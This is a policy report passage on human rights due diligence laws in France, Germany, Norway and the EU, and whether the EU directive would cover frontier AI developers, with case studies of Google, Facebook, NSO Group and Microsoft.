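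Of the three cases, this one is the most relevant to AI developers, because much of the harm from a model also happens after the developer has sold access to it. But the reasoning would be hard to apply to them. Nearly all fuel is burnt, whereas most customers of a general-purpose model will not misuse it, so a developer could argue that misuse is not inherent in its product. The French law also applies only to companies with headquarters in France. Even if a court required a developer to include misuse in its plan, the TotalEnergies ruling suggests that the developer would still decide whether to delay a release or redesign a model.

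### Germany: an agency without fines

The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the German law. Fines for the largest companies can reach 2% of annual turnover. Since the law creates no new claim for damages, a worker at a supplier would normally complain to the German buyer or to BAFA.

A Bundestag paper citing BAFA's report for 2024 lists 851 inspections on the agency's own initiative and 290 complaints that year. The agency rated the large majority of the companies it inspected as good or very good at carrying out their duties. The ratings cover companies' procedures, so a company could earn a good one even if conditions at its suppliers stayed the same.

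The government gave more detail about complaints in October 2025, when it answered questions from the opposition party Die Linke in the Bundestag's *Position der Bundesregierung zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2025):

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies covered by the law | about 5,200 |
| Complaints received since the law began | 557 |
| Share outside the law's duties or about companies it does not cover | 76% |
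| Complaint cases that BAFA decided to pursue | 74 |
| Of these, closed | 46 |
| Orders, fines, penalty payments or warnings in the pursued cases | 0 |

These zeros apply only to cases that began with a complaint. The members of parliament who asked the questions said they knew of formal decisions in investigations BAFA had opened itself. A closed case may also have ended with the company fixing the problem. Still, no complainant had obtained a binding order in almost three years. *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, by the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt, had found hardly any effective remedy through the complaint procedure after the first two years.

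The government then began to withdraw the threat of fines, before parliament had changed the law:

- **3 September 2025:** the cabinet approved a bill to abolish companies' annual reports and reduce the grounds for fines.
- **26 September 2025:** the economics ministry instructed BAFA to stop checking reports and to fine companies only over serious allegations.
- **7 November 2025:** BAFA's online reporting form went out of service, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026).
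- **16 January 2026:** the Bundestag debated the bill. It had still not voted by mid-August.
- **2 July 2026:** the governing coalition agreed to copy the much higher size thresholds in the EU's due diligence directive.

Under the government's definition, a serious allegation can involve any human right, but somebody must actually have suffered a violation. BAFA can therefore no longer fine a clothing brand for never checking its suppliers' fire exits if the exits are locked but nobody has been harmed. This removes the main sanction for failing to prevent harm, although due diligence is meant to prevent it. In the Paris case, by contrast, Yves Rocher was at fault for what it had failed to do before the dismissals.

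The agency has also lost staff. ZDFheute's investigation *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* found in August 2026 that the supply chain department had filled 83 of its 101 planned posts, and that only 38 of those were used for supply chain control. In an internal letter, the ministry welcomed BAFA's use of the department's staff for other work.

Copying the EU thresholds would leave the German law covering about 150 companies, van Rinsum (2026) reports in *Reformpaket der Koalition*. Grabosch (2026), in a legal opinion for campaigners, estimates that about 95% of the companies now covered would drop out. A cut on that scale may face a legal challenge, because the EU directive has a clause meant to stop states from weakening existing laws. The government had planned to evaluate by the end of June 2026 whether the law improved human rights, but its cabinet approved the first cuts without having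 decided how.

### What workers got from the German law

The most detailed account of results is *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (Schufft, 2026), a study for the campaign group Germanwatch and the Catholic aid agency Misereor. It draws on written reports and 21 interviews with people from unions, companies, business associations and campaign groups.

One truck driver was owed four months' wages, which a haulage company refused to pay even after the German trade union confederation intervened. The driver then complained to the company's customers, which the German law covered, and the company paid at once. In Turkey, a German retailer had gone to court to challenge a union's official recognition. It agreed to negotiate after the union threatened legal steps under the same law, and the resulting agreement substantially raised pay for almost 1,000 workers.

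Unions in Ecuador and Costa Rica used the German law to complain to four German supermarket chains about conditions on banana plantations. One supplier made payments to workers it had underpaid, another stopped using labour brokers, and workers at a third chain's suppliers began to receive the minimum wage. Two of the four chains still refused to work out effective measures with the people affected, so the Ecuadorian union complained to BAFA.

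Schufft, writing for organisations that support the law, chose these cases as examples of it working, so they cannot show how often it works. There is no comparison group either. But in the driver's case and the Turkish case, the company resisted ordinary pressure and gave way when someone invoked the law, which is fairly good evidence that the law made the difference. The study also records failures. After a complaint about Bangladesh, wage payments improved and overtime fell, but only in isolated cases, and BAFA did not involve the union that had complained. In road haulage, some companies tried to protect themselves with ineffective compliance reports instead of tackling exploitation.

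BAFA had issued no orders in complaint cases, so these gains came mostly because the customers feared trouble or now had staff to answer complaints. An adviser to truck drivers told Schufft that companies take complaints much more seriously than before. That pressure may not last after the changes since 2025. Interviewees said some companies had already cut posts and paused work on their supply chains because they expected weaker rules.

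Critics of the law have the opposite worry, that companies will stop buying from poor countries. The employer-funded German Economic Institute argues this in iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, citing a 22% fall in Germany's goods imports from developing countries in 2023, the law's first year. The conflict minerals rule shows that such a withdrawal can happen and do great harm. But a fall from one year to the next is weak evidence of withdrawal. Germany's imports from the rest of the world also fell in 2023, partly because energy prices came down from their 2022 peak. Comparing companies just above the size threshold with those just below it would be more convincing.

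Schufft acknowledges that there are few scientific studies of the law's effects and argues that changes at the far end of a supply chain take years.

### Norway: the right to ask

German complainants often cannot find out which company to complain about. Companies need not disclose their suppliers, and BAFA publishes no list of the companies the law covers. The government denies that this shuts people out, but it may help explain why three-quarters of the complaints fell outside the law. La Poste's union lost a similar argument when it asked for the list of subcontractors.

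Norway's Transparency Act addresses part of this problem. Anyone can write to a covered company and ask how it deals with actual or possible harm to human rights and working conditions, in general or for a particular product. The company normally has three weeks to answer, or up to two months if the request is very burdensome. It can refuse requests that are too vague or clearly unreasonable, and withhold business secrets. But it can't use those exceptions to hide an actual violation of fundamental human rights that it knows about.

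This goes further than the Guiding Principles, under which a company need not publish every problem it finds. A journalist could ask a Norwegian clothing brand about fire safety at the factory that made a particular shirt, and would not need to show a personal stake. How useful the answer is depends on how thoroughly the brand has checked the factory. A brand that relies on hurried social audits may honestly reply that it knows of no locked exits, even if there are some.

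The Norwegian act gives people information rather than a remedy. The Norwegian Consumer Authority can order a company to publish its account or answer a request, and can penalise it for refusing. A worker who learns from the answer that the brand knew about a hazard cannot claim compensation under the act. Any change in the factory depends on what customers, unions, investors or reporters do with the information.

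### Do the laws reward cosmetic compliance?

The legal scholar Ingrid Landau warned of this in *Human Rights Due Diligence and the Risk of Cosmetic Compliance* (2019). A law that requires a process lets the company decide much of what the process involves, and an inspector who cannot visit thousands of suppliers has little to check except policies, questionnaires and audits. In *Mandatory human rights due diligence laws in Europe: A mirage for rightsholders?* (2023), Surya Deva, another legal scholar, doubts that such laws alone can bring victims the changes they need.

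Another danger is that the paperwork will protect the company. If the law requires only reasonable efforts, a company facing a lawsuit can present its risk map, training records and audit certificates as proof of those efforts. The people harmed then have to show what was wrong with a process they never saw.

BAFA's favourable ratings and the orders against La Poste and TotalEnergies give this argument some support. A well-advised company could respond to the French cases by writing a more detailed plan and changing little else.

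Yves Rocher is evidence that paperwork alone does not protect a company from liability. The court held that neither the group's code of conduct nor the action it took after the dismissals excused the gap in its plans. But that gap was obvious, because the plans left out the subsidiaries altogether. A company that had listed the risk to unions in Turkey and taken a few modest steps would be harder to sue successfully, and no French court has yet decided such a case.

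Supporters of the laws reply that enforcement of any new statute starts slowly, and that the main achievement was to give people standing, the right to bring a case. This fits France well, where the first ruling on a plan took more than six years, but a union and dismissed workers in Turkey could sue without a regulator's permission.

Germany's problem is now weak enforcement rather than slowness. BAFA had filled most of its posts within a year, and people can still complain to it, but it has little left to threaten companies with. The German ministry could remove that threat with an instruction because it supervises the agency. A French minister could not instruct the judges and would have to ask parliament to change the law to get the same result.

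## Would the EU due diligence directive reach frontier AI developers?

The size thresholds that Germany's coalition plans to copy come from the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which the European Union adopted in 2024. A directive requires member states to pass national laws, which then bind companies. This directive would set a common standard for the largest companies, in place of differing national laws like those of France and Germany. It also covers foreign companies that sell enough in the EU, so it could apply to American AI developers.

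### What the directive requires

The duties largely follow the Guiding Principles. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), as amended this year, requires a company to take steps much like the OECD's six, consult the people affected and run a complaints procedure (Article 5). The company only has to take "appropriate measures", meaning steps that can deal with the harm effectively, are proportionate to its severity and likelihood, and are reasonably available (Article 3). A company that has taken them has complied, even if the harm still happens.

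Each member state must appoint a supervisory authority, and anyone with objective grounds for concern can ask it to investigate a company. The authority can order a company to stop an infringement, order it to provide remedy, and impose fines. If there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm, it can also take interim measures (Article 25). On paper, it could use such measures to delay the release of a dangerous model, if the directive covers the harm in question.

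The directive requires supervisory authorities to be legally and functionally independent and free from outside influence (Article 24). This would make it harder for a ministry to instruct an authority to restrict fines, as a German ministry did with BAFA.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the 2024 due diligence law. In explaining why, it cites an EU report on competitiveness that called due diligence "a major source of regulatory burden". The table shows the main changes and the articles that now contain them. Its descriptions of the earlier rules come from Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I*, a law firm's comparison of the two versions, and the European Commission's *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Frequently asked questions* (July 2024).

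| | 2024 version | Since the amendment | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU | 2(2) |
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 staff and €450 million turnover worldwide | Over 5,000 staff and €1.5 billion turnover worldwide | 2(1) |
| First search for harm | Map the company's operations and partners | Identify general risk areas from reasonably available information | 8(2) |
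| Last resort with a harmful partner | End the relationship | Suspend the relationship | 10(6), 11(7) |
| Damages for victims | EU-wide rules on liability | Each state decides when a company is liable | 29 |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover | 27(4) |
| Start for the largest companies | July 2027 | July 2029 | 37 |

The Commission had expected the original law to cover about 6,000 EU companies and 900 non-EU companies. Clifford Chance estimates that the new thresholds may remove 70% of them, which would leave roughly 2,000. The amendment also abolished the duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

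The new limit on the search for harm affects a clothing brand more than an AI developer. The brand will not normally ask its suppliers for information in this first search, so it could miss a subcontractor that nobody has written about. A developer already has its own test results, usage records and reports of abuse, and could hardly argue that these are not reasonably available. The limit would matter more for the people who label the developer's training data, if they work for a subcontractor.

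The change to the last resort is smaller than it looks. A company that cannot stop a partner's harm must still refuse new business with that partner and, where the law governing their relationship allows, suspend existing business until the problem is dealt with. It may continue the business if suspension would do manifestly more harm, or for as long as it can reasonably expect an improved action plan to work.

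The amendment to the directive weakened victims' right to compensation. The 2024 version would have made companies liable in every member state for damage that resulted from an intentional or negligent failure to prevent or end harm. Now victims have a right to full compensation only if national law makes the company liable. The amendment also removed a requirement that states apply their liability rules even when foreign law would otherwise govern the claim. States may still apply their own rules to harm abroad, as the Paris court did in the Yves Rocher case.

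### Which developers are large enough?

Whether the directive covers a company based outside the EU depends only on the company's turnover in the EU. There is no staff threshold because, as the Commission explained in 2024, checking how many people a foreign company employs would be very complicated. This makes AI developers easier to cover, since they can earn billions with a few thousand employees.

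At an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, the threshold of €1.5 billion is about $1.7 billion. Dividing that by a company's worldwide revenue gives the share of revenue it would have to earn in the EU to reach the threshold. The revenue figures below for Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta come from their annual results. OpenAI's figure is four times the quarterly revenue reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's comes from its February 2026 funding announcement, and the figure for Mistral, a French developer, comes from press reports early that year.

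| Company | Worldwide revenue | EU share needed | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion (2025) | 0.4% | Almost certainly |
| Microsoft | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | 0.6% | Almost certainly |
| Meta | $201 billion (2025) | 0.9% | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | about $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026) | 4.3% | Very probably |
| Anthropic | $14 billion a year (February 2026) | 12% | Probably |
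| Mistral | about $0.4 billion a year (early 2026) | Does not apply | No |

The EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy, so it would be very unusual for a global company to earn less than 1% of its revenue there. OpenAI would need to earn about 4% of its revenue in the EU to be covered, which is also a small share. Anthropic's figure is the least certain because it is old, but its revenue has grown since, so it now needs less than 12%.

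Mistral faces a different test because it is an EU company. To be covered, it would need more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover and more than 5,000 employees, and it is far short of both. The directive would therefore cover the large American developers but not Mistral, their best-known European rival.

A company must exceed its threshold in two consecutive financial years. For non-EU companies, the turnover that counts is from the year before the last financial year. When the rules begin in July 2029, the relevant year will be 2027 for a company whose accounts follow the calendar year.

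Turnover is also a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. Such a model could be used across Europe while its developer earned almost nothing there, and the directive would not apply to the developer.

Based on the same revenue figure, the largest possible fine for OpenAI would be 3% of $40 billion, or $1.2 billion. Under the 2024 version, states would have had to set the maximum at $2 billion or more. For Alphabet, the new maximum would be about $12 billion. Each maximum equals about eleven days of the company's revenue. An authority could impose much less, since it must consider how serious the infringement was and what the company did to put things right.

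### Does the directive cover what people do with a model?

Suppose a recruitment firm builds a tool on a developer's model to sort job applications, and the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Or suppose a teenager talks to the developer's own chatbot about suicide, and the chatbot encourages the idea.

The directive covers harm from the company's own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and those of its business partners in its "chain of activities" (Article 1). Upstream, this chain includes nearly everything that goes into a product or service. Downstream, it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners acting for the company or on its behalf, and not the product's use (Article 3).

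The recruitment firm is a business partner because it has a contract with the developer, but it does not distribute, transport or store anything on the developer's behalf. How it chooses applicants is therefore outside the chain. A cloud company that resold the model might count as a distributor, but the downstream part of the definition mentions only products, while the upstream part also mentions services. A developer could argue that access to a model over the internet is a service, not a product.

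In *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of*, Allison-Hope and Pielemeier (2025) argue that this does not settle the question. The chain of activities limits a company's responsibility for its business partners, but not for its own operations. Those operations include product design, so a company has to deal with harm that follows from its design choices, even if it occurs when someone uses the product. They add that individual consumers are not business partners. On this reading, the directive would cover the chatbot's conversation with the teenager if the developer's design or safeguards contributed to the harm.

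The Commission's guidance supports them. It states that when harm arises through the use of products and services, companies must "identify adverse impacts linked to their own operations" and make any necessary changes, including to the design. BSR, the consultancy that studied the Porgera claims, reads the guidance the same way. Its examples include how a developer designs an AI system to avoid biased results, and the sale of surveillance software to buyers likely to use it for persecution.

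Several provisions point in the same direction, and the 2026 amendment left them in place or repeated them:

- A company must, where relevant, change its own "design and distribution practices" to prevent harm (Article 10).
- The risk factors it must consider include those of its products and services (Article 8).
- The stakeholders it must consult include people whose rights its products or services could directly affect (Article 3).

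The narrower reading starts from the list of downstream activities. Lawmakers included three and left out use, although campaigners had asked them to include it. In a letter to the negotiators, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) called for the law to cover harm from the design, sale and use of technology, whether by the company or by others. It also objected to efforts by the Council, which represents the member states, to narrow the downstream part. Allison-Hope and Pielemeier themselves describe the final wording as a compromise to satisfy European manufacturers, who feared legal responsibility for what third parties did. If every harmful use could count as a result of the company's design, the compromise would have given those manufacturers little protection.

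The reference to design can also be read more narrowly. It appears beside purchasing practices, and a clothing brand that changes its designs late can cause midnight shifts at a factory. On this reading, the brand could comply by finalising its designs earlier, without considering how customers use its products.

The Commission's guidance does not resolve this, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the directive. The guidance also does not specify how close the link between a harm and the company's operations must be. The Commission is now preparing fuller guidelines, and its *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026) has a section on purchasing practices but none on product design or use. This omission is only weak evidence of how the Commission interprets the law, since the questionnaire collects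 practical experience and does not define the law's scope. But it suggests that technology companies should not expect detailed instructions on product design or use.

Allison-Hope and Pielemeier have the better argument about a developer's own choices. The directive puts no limit on "own operations", and training a chatbot or deciding which requests it refuses is clearly something the developer does itself. Their argument is weaker for the recruitment firm. A supervisor could ask whether the developer had tested its model for bias against women, but probably could not require it to check how each customer hires people, because most customers are outside the chain of activities. The duty to suspend a relationship applies to partners in that chain, so the directive also gives a developer little cause to refuse a customer, which is one of the four signs of constraint.

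Compensation would be hard to obtain even on the broad reading. A company must provide remedy if it caused the harm alone or jointly with others, but if only a business partner caused it, any remedy is voluntary (Article 12). A developer would presumably blame the recruitment firm. The applicants would then have to show that the model itself was biased, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The directive would help them, because courts must be able to order a company to disclose evidence if claimants first show that their claim is plausible (Article 29).

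The directive's geographical scope is also disputed. A covered company's duties extend to its operations worldwide, so a harmful chatbot conversation in Nairobi could count as much as one in Paris. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, in its answers to the Commission's consultation in July 2026, suggested limiting obligations to activities and relationships with "a genuine link to the EU market". If the Commission agreed, a developer might have to examine its chatbot's effects on teenagers in Europe but not elsewhere.

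### Which rights count?

An annex lists the rights that companies must consider. Many entries reflect the problems of factories, farms and mines, including forced labour, child labour, unsafe working conditions, restrictions on trade unions, polluted water and eviction from land. These entries would cover much of a developer's upstream activity, such as the pay of data labellers or a data centre that used up a town's drinking water.

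Several harms from the use of AI also correspond to a listed right. The list includes unequal treatment in employment, which covers the biased recruitment tool. A fake sexual image of a real person could violate the protection of privacy and reputation, and the list separately includes the protection of children from sexual exploitation. The right to life would be relevant to the teenager's case and to a model that helped someone make a weapon.

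The list doesn't name freedom of expression, the right to vote, the right to a fair trial or equal treatment outside employment. It therefore wouldn't cover a chatbot that censored political criticism, or a model that judges relied on and that invented evidence. But the directive also covers unlisted rights if they appear in one of the human rights treaties it names, which include the main UN covenant on civil and political rights. Three further conditions apply: a company must be capable of abusing the right, the abuse must directly impair an interest that the treaty protects, and the company must have been able to reasonably foresee the risk (Article 3).

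Foreseeability may be the hardest condition to meet for a general-purpose model, because people use it in ways nobody planned. A developer could truthfully say that it had not expected a particular use. But it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable if it had found the danger in its own tests or described it in a safety report. This gives developers a reason not to test for harm to unlisted rights, although the duty to look for harm should partly offset it.

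### A law that starts in 2029

Member states have until 26 July 2028 to pass laws implementing the directive, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029. The original timetable started with the largest companies in July 2027. That group would probably have included OpenAI, Alphabet and Microsoft as they were in 2026, so the amendment gives them two more years.

As of December 2026, the directive's start date is about 32 months away. In the 32 months since April 2024, OpenAI's best public model has gone from a version of GPT-4 to a version of GPT-6. Developers will have replaced today's models several times before any supervisor can ask about them, and people harmed in the meantime will have no claim under the directive.

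Companies that have to publish an annual due diligence statement must do so for financial years from January 2030, and they have up to 12 months after the year ends, so the first statements could appear as late as December 2031. The Commission must review how well the directive works by July 2031, including whether to revise the definition of the chain of activities (Article 36), and it may have little evidence about AI by then. The Commission must publish its main guidelines by July 2027, but the directive sets no deadline for guidance on particular sectors.

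The routine checks are also infrequent. A company must review its measures at least every five years, and a developer might release a dozen models in that time. The company must review them sooner if there is a significant change or it has reason to think new risks have arisen (Article 15). The release of a much more capable model ought to qualify, but the directive requires this review "without undue delay after" the change, whereas the Guiding Principles say a company should assess its impacts before it launches a product. A supervisor could still argue that a developer must look for possible harm before release in order to prevent it, as Article 10 requires. But no provision expressly makes a developer finish an assessment before it launches a model, so the directive is more likely to lead to design changes than to a delayed release.

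Member states can address AI before 2029. The amendment stops them from adding to most of the directive's general due diligence duties, but they may still impose stricter duties for specific products, services or situations. The EU's stated reasons for allowing this include "emerging specific risks" for which due diligence might be important. A national law requiring due diligence for chatbots marketed to children would probably be allowed, as long as it did not conflict with other EU law such as the AI Act. A law covering the whole AI industry would probably not be allowed, because the amendment's explanatory text rules out national due diligence rules for an entire sector.

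## Has due diligence changed what technology companies build and sell?

The EU directive will not bind any company before July 2029, so most of what technology companies have done about human rights has been voluntary. Their main tool is the human rights impact assessment, a study of how one product, project or market affects people's rights. A company usually hires outside experts to do the study and decides how much to publish.

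### Google: limits set before launch

In 2019 Google was developing software that recognises famous people in film and television footage, so a studio could find every scene with a particular actor. A government might also want the software, for instance to make a broadcaster find and remove footage of a politically active singer. Google hired the consultancy BSR to assess the software before launch. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) sets out the risks and Google's response to each.

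| Risk | What Google planned |
|---|---|
| Nobody agrees on who counts as a celebrity, so the database could include children | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily seeking media attention |
| People may not have given informed consent | Let celebrities ask for removal |
| Customers could run the software on news footage or closed-circuit television | Allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has consent to use |
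| Customers could use it for surveillance or censorship | Sell only to approved entertainment, media and sports companies with a permitted use |

BSR described most of these limits as things Google "intends" to do, but at least one took effect. At launch, only media and entertainment companies that passed a manual review could use the software, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud launches Celebrity Recognition service*. Google thus showed two of the four signs of constraint, by changing the product and refusing customers.

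It is less certain that the assessment was the reason. Google Cloud credited BSR with an "essential role" in shaping the software and its rules, but that is the company's own account. Google had also announced in December 2018 that it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition, so it would probably have restricted its customers even without the assessment. The narrow definition of a celebrity and the right to opt out are better evidence of BSR's influence, because both follow its recommendations and BSR worked with the product team while the software could still change.

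Refusing everyone except entertainment companies probably lost Google few sales, because it had planned the software for them from the start. Google also had little way to check how approved customers used the software, and BSR warned that rejected customers might buy from a less careful company.

### Facebook: an assessment after the violence

Starting in August 2017, the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, drove hundreds of thousands of people into Bangladesh. About 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook, which had no staff in the country. Some users spread hatred of the Rohingya on the site, and so did the army, partly through pages disguised as independent news.

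Facebook paid for BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). BSR began the research in May 2018, nine months after the attacks in Myanmar started, consulted about 60 people and visited the country twice. It concluded that Facebook had greatly widened freedom of expression there, but had also become useful to people who wanted to incite violence. Local people told BSR that Facebook's rules were mostly sound but poorly enforced. Some campaigners felt that the company had left them to find the dangerous posts.

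Facebook published the study in November 2018. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on the company's behalf that it had not done enough before 2018. By that November, Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, started to remove false information that might contribute to imminent violence, and banned 20 military officials and organisations.

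These were real changes in conduct, but most began before BSR had finished its assessment. Facebook banned the military accounts in August, while BSR was still working. Facebook itself found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in late 2017, 52% in the second quarter of 2018, when the study had barely begun, and 63% in the third quarter. These figures do not measure how much hate speech Facebook missed. One person told BSR that Facebook had acted seriously only after four years of appeals, when a letter from local organisations attracted attention. Public pressure therefore explains the timing better than the assessment does.

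BSR may have had more influence on what Facebook did later. It recommended that Facebook preserve removed posts as evidence and share them with international investigators, and by August 2020 Facebook was giving a UN investigation material it had saved in 2018. BSR also recommended similar studies in other dangerous markets. Facebook published three more in 2020, on Cambodia, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, but only as summaries, as BSR's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020) notes.

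BSR's Myanmar study was narrow in scope. It was not an audit of Facebook, and BSR was not asked to judge whether the company's policies worked in practice. The key recommendations included telling victims where they could seek remedy, but did not include compensation from Facebook. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the result "anodyne" and suggested that news outlets had taken it for a confession partly because of Warofka's note.

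### NSO Group: a human rights policy for spyware

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a program called Pegasus that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. The company has a detailed human rights policy and has said publicly that it was developing a programme to implement the Guiding Principles. Customers must agree to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism and to report misuse immediately, and NSO's contracts allow it to cut them off. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) has sections on oversight, risk assessment and due diligence.

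The abuses continued. In February 2025 Amnesty International found that Pegasus had been used against two Serbian journalists, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Amnesty had now documented such attacks on Serbian civil society three times in two years. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that the rector of the University of Belgrade, a prominent supporter of the student protest movement, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. By then NSO had been publicly warned about Serbia repeatedly, and a working due diligence process would have followed up those warnings.

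NSO has long said that it cannot see the data its customers collect, which would limit how much misuse it could detect. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, disputed this on 2 December 2026 after a long investigation into the previous government's use of Pegasus. He alleged that NSO had full access to what Polish officials took from their opponents' phones (Smalley, 2026, *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware*). Prosecutors say the previous government spied on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. If Tusk is right, NSO could have checked whether these people were suspected criminals or politicians.

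The policy may have stopped some sales. NSO's earlier annual reports gave figures for customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated over human rights. These would count as refusals, but outsiders cannot check them because NSO does not publish its customer list. The January 2026 report left out the figures, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). That month, NSO answered none of the questions in a due diligence guide for investors, according to *NSO Group did not respond to investor guide on high risk technologies* (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre).

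A court has done more than the policy to restrict NSO. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO for hacking its users, and in May 2025 a US jury awarded it more than $167 million. Amnesty International welcomed the verdict in *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a "momentous win"* (2025). The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. In May 2026, when that order was before an appeals court, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) joined other groups in defending it. The damages are for WhatsApp, not for the people whose phones NSO's customers hacked.

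### Microsoft: two reviews of the same customer

Microsoft sells cloud storage and AI services to the Israeli military. Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military was using them in the war in Gaza, and some Microsoft staff objected to the company's role. Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm. After interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or publish the firm's report.

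On 6 August, The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources in the unit said it had used the recordings to plan air strikes. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it ordered a second review, this time by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

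The first review failed much as social audits do, because it relied on people who had reason to hide the truth. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the best-informed staff in Israel had told the reviewers the least. Some of those employees had served in Unit 8200. The second review used Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, emails and data on the unit's storage use in the Netherlands, and, like the first, did not examine the customer's files. Much of this evidence was presumably available during the first review, but the reviewers did not yet have The Guardian's article to guide their search. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

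Microsoft thus refused a customer, at least in part, but this may have protected few Palestinians. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Amazon did not comment. A spokesperson for protesters told SiliconANGLE (2025) that most of Microsoft's contract with the military remained in place.

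Since then, Microsoft has mostly changed its procedures. In December 2025 its shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well its due diligence worked, as The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) reports. Microsoft closed the investigation in June 2026 with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in which it promised closer review of national security contracts before signing, checks on employees who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that the summary does not mention that senior managers had left the Israeli subsidiary. Rights groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked Microsoft in May to publish the investigation's findings, but it released only this short account.

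Microsoft's review of contracts before signing could matter more than its decision to cut off Unit 8200, if the company uses the review to turn customers away. Nobody outside Microsoft can yet tell whether it has done so.

### Timing, publicity and cost

Google's assessment was the only one done before launch and the only one that visibly shaped the product itself. Facebook and Microsoft had products that millions of people or large customers already used, and they responded by enforcing their rules more strictly. But Google's case was also the easiest, since the software was new and its market small. Four cases are too few to tell whether the product changed because the assessment came early or because changing it was easy.

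Facebook and Microsoft made their changes after publicity, but years of bad publicity did not stop the abuse of NSO's product. The most likely explanation is that the companies depend on different groups. Microsoft's employees occupied its president's office, and its investors asked questions. NSO sells to governments, and some of them wanted Pegasus for purposes that NSO's own policy forbids. Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis software to the Israeli military, also faced heavy criticism. Its chief executive defended the work and admitted that some employees had left over it, according to IHRB's commentary.

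Microsoft's existing rules still mattered. Its ban on mass surveillance gave it a contractual reason to cut off Unit 8200 and gave critics a promise to hold it to. IHRB points to another incentive, the risk of breaking privacy law in Europe, where the recordings were stored. A company with neither the promise nor the legal risk might have waited for public attention to fade.

None of the three companies that changed gave up anything central to its business. Facebook's 99 reviewers cost it very little, and Microsoft kept most of its Israeli military contract. NSO would have had to refuse the kind of customer it depends on. For a frontier AI developer, limiting what one customer can do with a model would be a cost like Microsoft's. Delaying the model would cost far more, and none of these cases shows voluntary due diligence leading a company to do anything that expensive.

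### The Global Network Initiative

All four companies except NSO belong to the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, after Yahoo gave the Chinese government data that helped to imprison a journalist. Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression, especially when governments demand that they hand over data or remove content.

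GNI also checks whether members keep this promise. At the time of the Myanmar study, it did so every two years. Each company hires an assessor from a GNI-approved list. The assessor examines the company's policies and a selection of real cases, such as a police request for someone's messages, and reports in confidence to GNI's board. The board decides whether the company is making a good-faith effort to follow the principles and is improving over time. The public gets a summary.

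A GNI assessment is more demanding than a social audit in one respect, because human rights groups sit on the board and can question the company. But companies also sit on the board, and they are judged on effort rather than results. The company also chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement that made auditors lenient in Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment, although GNI limits the choice to a list of approved assessors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left GNI in October 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. US secrecy orders prevented companies from discussing what they gave the government, and the foundation would no longer vouch for statements that relied on the companies' accounts of their own security. An assessor who cannot see secret orders would miss some of the most serious cases.

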